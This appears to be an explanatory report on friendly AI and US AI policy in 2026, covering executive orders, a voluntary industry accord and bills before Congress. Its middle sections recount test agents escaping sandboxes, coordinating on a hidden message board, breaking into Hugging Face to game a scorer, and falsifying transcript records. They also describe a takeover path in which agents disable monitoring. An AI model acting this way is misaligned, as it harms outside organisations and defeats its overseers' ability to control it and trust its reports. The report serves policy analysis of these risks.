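# Making "friendly AI" a political priority: what a US policy agenda for controlling advanced AI would involve

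## What "friendly AI" means and why government became involved

Friendly AI is a technical term for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whose own aims are reliably good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined it. A polite chatbot can still be unfriendly in this sense. Researchers now call most work on this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For years the subject interested theorists far more than politicians. In 2026 it reached Congress and the White House, where proposals include funding safety research, testing models before release, holding companies liable for harm, controlling chip exports and banning some kinds of AI.

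### The original idea

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the first full statement of the idea. It defines friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This includes systems far beyond human ability, since Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might quickly pass the human level.

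Friendly AI cannot rely on safety methods that work only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false, because those methods will fail later. Designers should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force, so safety has to come from the AI's goals.

From the start, there was no agreement on which actions count as friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers, roughly summarized as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Whose wishes should decide this is as much a political question as a technical one, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard later argued over it with friendly AI researchers.

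Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that designers should build in the goal of not harming people from the beginning. Because designs have flaws and the system goes on learning, they should also make sure that this goal survives every later change, which is harder. Suppose that a system rewrites itself 100 times and that each rewrite has an independent 99% chance of leaving its goals intact. The chance that the original goals survive all 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 99% is invented, but the example shows why preserving the goals nearly always may not be good enough. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) ranked another danger of AI first, which is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

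The term "friendly AI" fell out of use from around 2015, according to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place. "Alignment" replaced it, but the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. A system that faithfully carries out a malicious user's plans is aligned with that user but not friendly to anyone else.

Government had a small part in the early plans. In the policy chapter of the 2001 text, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with minus signs and gave the only plus to "selective support". Others saw a larger role for the state, including the law professor John McGinnis, who wanted it to fund friendly AI research.

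### Three goals that policy debate runs together

People who call for safe or beneficial AI may want any of these:

- An AI with good aims, which would act well even if nobody could stop it.
- An AI that people can restrain, meaning that they can confine it, correct it or switch it off whatever its aims are.
- An AI whose benefits are widely shared, so that the gains do not stay with a few owners.

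All three goals appear in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI describes how it trains models to behave well, asks that AI systems "always remain under meaningful human control", and restates its mission of benefiting all of humanity. Although a company can hold all three goals at once, a law usually serves only one of them.

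Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want a law requiring certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch", the ability to stop their systems after a breach. Such a law would help restrain AI systems, but it would not change their aims, and the companies would keep the profits and control of the switch. By Yudkowsky's standard, a system with a kill switch might still not be friendly, and a sufficiently capable one might find a way to keep the switch from working.

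Developers cannot yet reliably establish what a model's aims are, so there is still a case for kill switches as a fallback. But a kill switch restrains a model without making its aims friendly, so a politician who promises friendly AI and delivers a kill switch has not kept that promise.

### The technical vocabulary

Most proposals apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but each bill defines them differently. One way is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A model trained with 10^25 operations took ten times as many as one trained with 10^24. Because compute is an input, it gives only a rough idea of how dangerous the resulting model is, but there is an old argument for tracking it. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the argument, made in 2001, that powerful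 computers let programmers with less understanding build AI by brute force, while making that AI friendly still takes understanding. More computing power therefore makes AI easier to build relative to friendly AI.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially dangerous things. To measure the most a model can do, rather than what it tends to do, testers may switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, which makes the test riskier.

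Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. It worries people because each generation could arrive faster than the last, with fewer humans checking the work.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom thought such a system might become unstoppable, so he called it crucial to give the system human-friendly motivations. The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force announced on 4 October 2026, deals with AI policy broadly, and its name does not imply that anyone has built what Bostrom described.

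### Why companies may buy too little safety

The standard economic case for government involvement is that a developer guided by profit alone has too little incentive to prevent accidents when part of the harm would fall on others. As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. It would save society $100 million on average, but if the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, it would save the developer only $20 million. The developer would skip the precaution, although society as a whole would gain from it.

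Competition gives even a cautious company a reason to shorten its tests, because a rival may reach customers first. Concern for reputation and fear of lawsuits discourage this, but it is difficult to know how strongly they do so before an accident, as opposed to after one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the argument gained a concrete example in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a job on its own) is given software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to the report, it relied on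 sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and OpenAI's own systems. The agents did share one service, an internal server from which they could install software.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on that server. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

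The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task posted a request for help on a new message board. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents, all supposed to work in isolation, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

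The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to get further into the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

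Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve as set. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They still broke into another company because they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained.

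Some agents also tried to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but a human reading the transcript would have seen the same false entry.

### Other laboratories' models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own test records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Claude might have reached the internet in 141,006 runs. In six of these, or about one in 23,500, it broke into the real systems of three organisations, in three separate incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic found all three only after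 it began looking on 23 July.

These cases are weaker evidence about the models' aims than the OpenAI case is. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside partner, was misconfigured and did have access. A model that attacks a real company believing it is an exercise has made a different mistake from one that writes down that its target is out of bounds and continues anyway. The cases reflect just as badly on supervision, since about three months passed between the first intrusion and its discovery.

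### How close this came to loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them. OpenAI did stop the July agents by shutting down the test runs and locking away the research model, but the attack had faded before OpenAI knew of it. A large share of the agents went silent together around the start of 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

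The first two goals, restraint and good aims, both failed here. The sandbox did not fully contain the agents, and many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope but joined it anyway, while a few refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission.

One reason for calm is that the safeguards had been deliberately lowered. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI produced both figures itself after the incident, and the monitoring was not running on the tests that went wrong.

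The independent inquiry also had limits. OpenAI set its dates and could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

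Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the test-cheating of six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the path Cotra describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands them more and more of its work. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The 50% figure is an impression, and nobody has observed the later steps. The July agents were after test scores, and Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from people.

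There is much better evidence for a smaller claim, that agents got out of an enclosure a leading laboratory had tested and trusted, cooperated without anyone asking them to, and continued for days before the alarm that led to a full investigation. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat. That complicates any policy that relies on testing dangerous models safely before release.

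It also made AI safety a concern outside the laboratory. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but bore part of the damage, which is a small example of the economists' argument. OpenAI then paused some of its training, at what it called "significant cost and delays", so a company will sometimes accept losses for safety once the harm is public. In a September poll reported by Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast", although the poll cannot show how much of that unease came from the break-ins. By December, Democrats were preparing to take over Congress and planning AI legislation, and some Republicans had joined them in proposing to slow the technology down.

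## What the federal government does now, and the bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to test a frontier model or ask permission before releasing it. Instead, there are several executive orders, a one-page accord that six companies signed, and a White House task force. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers Congress has already given them. It cannot create new powers, and any later president can revoke it.

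### The orders before June 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers (Linklaters, law firm, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and later that month issued Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House released an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its security measures mainly concern export controls and foreign adversaries who might exploit American technology (Skadden, law firm, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). A further order in December 2025 targeted state AI laws.

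On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of a draft of the next executive order because he did not want anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", a remark quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

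### What the June 2026 order does

The signed order is number 14409, and its text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers. The part on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme that works like this:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
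2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get this early access.

The order sets 30 days as the maximum period of access before a model's release to trusted partners, so a developer that offers two days complies. Some summaries, including Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), less precisely describe the access as coming 30 days before deployment. Trusted partners can have a model long before the public does. On the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was still limiting its Mythos model to selected organisations,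 including banks and large technology companies, although it had just added another 150.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. So the order creates no licence, but it does not rule out an agency stopping a model by other means.

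In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes a shift between the Biden and Trump orders from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to security against cyberattacks and similar threats. The new test measures whether a model can break into computers, so a model with bad aims but mediocre hacking skills would fall outside the scheme. The test does not measure whether a model would break in without being told to, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant by friendliness.

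A presidential memorandum three days later addressed control more directly. It required national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but this applies only to systems the government itself uses. The June order also provided no new money. One of its main measures is a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, but the Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically requested funding for it in fiscal year 2027.

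### The White House Accord

By September the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins were public, and the administration turned to the companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, as listed in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

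The Accord opens by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
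- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that any problems get fixed.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside body independently assesses whether the same controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and oversee the repairs.

In the remaining clauses, the companies commit to meeting regularly to set standards and acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They promise to carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

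The first layer goes further than the June order, because it mentions alignment and treats a model's unintended hacking as something the company must prevent. If OpenAI had kept that promise in July, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened. But promising to prevent such hacking does not give a company a way to do it, and OpenAI had already believed that its sandboxes would hold.

The audit clause is weaker than it sounds. The auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, so an inadequate control that works as designed would pass. There is also no shared standard to catch such a control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor's findings go to the board of the company that hired the auditor, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

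The Accord has no penalty for companies that break their word. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

A company that advertised an audit and then skipped it would still risk its reputation, and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers or investors. But such a claim would depend on a false statement, so it would not apply to a company that openly withdrew from the Accord.

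The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm also sees a legal risk in the clause about regular meetings. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, or deliberately slow it so that safety work can keep up. Companies that try to make the Accord stricter by agreeing limits among themselves could therefore invite more lawsuits. Congress could remove that risk by writing the limits into law or granting an exemption, which the president can't do by signing a pact.

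### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

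Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

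The Force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. Kupor, its vice chair, has suggested that the report may go beyond self-policing. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said that the Force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. He discussed one possibility in which outside auditors would report to company boards, while officials would keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. That would fill the largest gap in the Accord, but so far it is only an idea he raised in an interview.

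Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December and came away with dates, which the White House published and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for the internal controls |
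| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

According to the White House, the companies agreed to the December date, and a developer outside the Accord has no deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, makes the date sound more binding than it is by describing it as a deadline that the Force set for frontier developers. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against for the first few weeks.

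The dates do make the promises easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. It will take longer to find out whether the auditors are any good.

### How far the government already influences releases

One of the new bills would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the voluntary scheme is mandatory in practice, and the White House and Congress are arguing partly about whether to put an existing power into law.

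Some evidence supports this view. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, sees many of them before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI made early agreements giving the department access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions too, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Testing gives officials a chance to object, but the agreements do not require companies to heed their objections.

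The Congressional Research Service paper also lists a much more coercive approach by the administration, "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The paper does not name the legal power behind the demand. The government disclaimed licensing in June, yet by early July it had made a company withdraw a model. Other developers that saw this may be more reluctant to decline a voluntary review.

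The review is mostly hidden from the public. The administration went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August, but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Their concern is reasonable, because under the June order the government helps choose which companies get early access to a powerful model. A bank with early access can fix its software before attackers obtain similar tools, while other banks have to wait.

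On the available evidence, officials can see many models early, have a say in who gets some of them first, and have stopped at least one. This falls short of a licensing system. One forced suspension does not show that every release needs approval, and there is no public record of the government clearing models one by one. Officials act without a published threshold for intervening or a procedure for appeal. The June order expressly creates no right that a court could enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the review treated it unfairly can't use the order as grounds to sue.

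Supporters of voluntary measures therefore can't claim that companies are free of government interference. Licensing would, in one respect, restrict officials as well as companies, since a statute can set deadlines and grounds for refusal that an informal demand lacks.

### The case for voluntary measures

People who favour the present course believe that binding rules would slow American companies without making anyone safer. Kupor told his interviewer that there was "no magical kill switch" to stop adversaries from advancing the technology if the United States slowed down. On this view, if China is going to build very capable AI anyway, American companies should build it first, and the government should use their models to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. The June order also links security to rapid deployment.

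They also think much of the necessary law exists. Someone who uses AI to steal from a bank is already committing a crime, and the June order tells prosecutors to prioritize existing laws against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. Kupor pointed to product liability law for cases where the developer is at fault. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, defended the White House's recommendations to Congress on similar grounds. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), he argues that new state rules would hold developers responsible for harms caused by other people, and so direct enforcement away from "bad actors and toward deep pockets".

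Legislation would also take longer. The Accord's first deadlines fall about three months after its signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the new bills, would take effect 18 months after it became law. They call that delay the bill's biggest problem. An imperfect audit in January may be more useful than a careful one in 2028, particularly if models keep improving as fast as they have this year.

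The main reply is that no one can enforce a voluntary promise. A voluntary scheme works best on companies that would have behaved well without it, and the risk may come from one that would not. The Congressional Research Service names three ways the June scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The largest firms have cooperated so far, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. It is hard to know whether they would still cooperate if a review threatened to delay an important release while a rival was about to launch.

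Existing criminal law is also better suited to misuse than to the events of July. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors could charge a criminal who directed an AI agent at the same servers, but they have no obvious defendant when an agent chooses the target itself. Liability law may work better because it can cover carelessness, although it applies only after the damage is done.

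Competition is a stronger argument against slowing AI down than against compulsory testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the NSA to review powerful models before deployment, and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. According to MeriTalk, his American AI Security Act would allow 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension. The administration already asks companies for up to 30 days under its voluntary scheme, so a company that gives the full period would lose little extra time under the bill unless the government used the extension. If officials missed their deadline, the company could deploy the model.

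Besides the wait, the bill has the drawback that a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, which might be expensive or mistaken, before deploying its model. But this is an objection to giving the NSA that much authority, and it would apply just as much if China had no AI industry. The case for keeping the test itself voluntary looks weak, because the companies that already take part would give up little if it became compulsory, and the government most needs to test the ones that refuse.

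### The main bills

Three of the bills before Congress (SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mostly in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove. The American AI Security Act is narrower and relies on the NSA. The table is current as of early December 2026.

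| Bill or draft | Sponsors | Date and status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original | Reps. Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) | Under consideration in October 2026; since revised | Require internal risk management and independent evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | Public by 4 December 2026; Obernolte not formally on it | Evaluate models and allow the government to block them, without binding federal safety standards |
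| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Introduced around the start of December 2026 | License advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft, published around the start of December 2026; no bill number | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R) | Introduced 10 November 2026; before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees | Require NSA review before deployment |

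An AI Kill Switch bill deals with shutdown, and a Ban Artificial Superintelligence bill would prohibit what most of the other proposals would regulate. Other proposals include a National AI Charter and legislation drafted by Anthropic. Among the older texts, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing.

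None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. They also describe SAFE AI as the only current bipartisan bill, though the American AI Security Act also has a Republican sponsor, Lawler.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A binding AI law in the next two years therefore needs either Trump's agreement or support from many more Republicans than the one or two who have signed on to these bills.

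## Public money: safety research, and a government AI project

Funding research takes less political agreement than regulating companies, because Congress already funds science every year through spending bills, and a grant programme needs neither a new regulator nor a developer's consent. The government could also build advanced AI itself, or take control of the companies that do. Research funding could waste money or speed up the wrong research, but a government that owned the most capable model could do much more damage, because it would also decide what the model is used for.

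### McGinnis's case for funding friendly AI

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that the United States should support civilian research into friendly AI instead of banning or heavily regulating AI. His main objection to restriction was that nobody could enforce it. If the United States gave up advanced AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. A worldwide ban would need inspectors, and their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors because building a bomb takes large facilities, while AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage". He thought even a domestic ban would be difficult to police.

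McGinnis also rejected a proposal by Bill Joy, a former chief technologist at Sun Microsystems, that scientists swear an oath against dangerous AI research. He expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. He thought governments would stop others from keeping the oath, and private industry would tempt the rest with money. He also argued that even a sincere scientist could not predict which discoveries would matter.

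McGinnis was fairly optimistic about the technical problem. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but it did not make AI, so he saw no reason to assume that an AI would want power. He accepted that such a drive could emerge by accident, or that developers could produce it by making AI systems compete in a kind of tournament. He thought indifference to people was the more likely danger, and that programmers could correct it by making the system weigh human values. If friendly AI stayed ahead in computing power, it could help people guard against less friendly AI.

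Some of this is now out of date. Anyone can still experiment with small models at home, but training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a project in someone's garage. That weakens his case against restriction, but not his case for funding. Indifference has also been harder to fix than he expected, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

McGinnis's plan for spending the money has held up better. He thought the government knew too little to write requirements for a friendly AI project, or even to define the finished product. That also made a prize unattractive, since judges need a clear target to award one. He proposed copying the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. There, researchers propose their own projects, panels of outside scientists score them, and the agency uses the scores to decide what to fund.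 McGinnis wanted panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists to choose projects that would both advance AI and come with suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow only after it had shown results.

McGinnis preferred peer review to regulation because it requires officials to know less. A regulator has to write a rule in advance and apply it to everyone, which is hard when nobody knows the right rule. A peer review panel can judge one proposal at a time, back two competing approaches and change its mind the following year. He suggested using peer review more widely for technical questions that bureaucratic mandates handle badly.

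A peer review panel has no authority over anyone who does not want a grant. If publicly funded researchers found a reliable way to catch a model falsifying its own records, a developer could still ignore the method because it slows down training. Peer review can therefore replace regulation for finding out which methods work, but not for making companies use them. Panels would also struggle to find impartial members, since so many of the people who understand frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that build them.

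### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the dangerous systems arrive sooner. McGinnis's selection rule would encourage such research, because his panels would look for projects that both advance AI and make it safer.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce more answers of that kind. Researchers developed the method partly because what people want is hard to write down as a precise formula. It advanced alignment, but it also turned erratic text generators into assistants that millions of people would pay for, which brought more money and competition into the field.

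Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could have a similar effect. A researcher who can see how a model reaches an answer might discover that it is pursuing a hidden aim, but an engineer could use the same methods to find out why the model is bad at chemistry and make it better.

Federal policy treats this overlap as an advantage. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the White House plan, justifies funding interpretability on the grounds that officials can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. With better research, the government could "use AI systems to their fullest potential" in national security. *Securing American AI Leadership*, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, sent to the White House as advice in 2025, likewise presents explainable AI as a way to speed up adoption. If the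 research works, the government will hand more important decisions to AI, which is fine if the systems' safety has grown at least as much as officials' confidence in them.

The objection justifies choosing projects carefully, but not refusing to fund any. Companies will pay for research that improves their products whether or not the government does, so a public grant for it changes little. They have less reason to pay for a method that only reveals problems, such as a test for whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. A funding panel could ask applicants whether a company would do the work without the grant, and favour projects that companies would not do. This would drop half of McGinnis's rule, since a project would no longer have to advance AI to qualify.

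Nobody has a good measure of how much a given project speeds up AI compared with how much safer it makes AI. People who expect advanced AI within a few years may accept a small acceleration to get a working safety method in time, while those who think it is decades away have more reason to avoid speeding it up.

### What the government spends

Federal budgets do not list alignment research separately, so there is no reliable total. The sums announced for individual programmes are small:

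| Funder | Programme | Announced amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, grants launched in 2023 with private donors | $20 million |
| NSF | National Deep Inference Fabric, launched in 2024 to let researchers study the insides of large models | About $9 million |
| Commerce Department | US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 |
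| UK AI Security Institute and partners | The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 | £15 million at launch |

These figures cover different periods, and the table leaves out a good deal. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had a centre for AI security research since 2023. Much of this work concerns reliability or resistance to attack, which only some definitions of alignment include.

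The Action Plan called for a new DARPA programme, run with CAISI and the NSF, to work on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system in check even if its aims are bad) and robustness against deliberate attempts to fool AI systems. It also recommended that the Energy Department and the NSF build places to test AI systems in secure, realistic settings. But a White House plan can't appropriate money, so agencies have to find it in their existing budgets or get it from Congress.

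The British programme offers grants of up to £1 million, plus access to computing power, and researchers abroad can apply. At launch it was worth about $20 million, roughly the same as the NSF's safety programme, though the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. Companies and charities provided part of the money, so British taxpayers contributed less than the total.

Public funding is hard to compare with company spending because developers do not publish a standard figure for safety research. They also have strong reasons to call a lot of ordinary product work "safety", and their priorities can change quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following May.

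The government spends far more as a customer. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, for using AI across the department, was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is up to $100 million a year for a single supplier, ten times what Congress set aside for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024.

### What public money could buy

Companies publish safety research, and some of it is very good. But each mostly studies its own models, and has little reason to pay for tools that would help its rivals or to report failed experiments. Each company also decides which outsiders may examine its models, and for how long.

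The Federation of American Scientists proposed a national initiative on explainability to fill some of these gaps. It would take the Human Genome Project as its model, in which governments coordinated laboratories to map human DNA and made the results public. The initiative would build open models, datasets and tools, and catalogue the strengths and weaknesses of different explanation methods. It would also set "common tasks", which are shared problems with fixed data and agreed scoring. Researchers could use these to see which methods work better, which is difficult now because laboratories can claim to have explained a model's behaviour while using different models and different ideas of what counts as an explanation.

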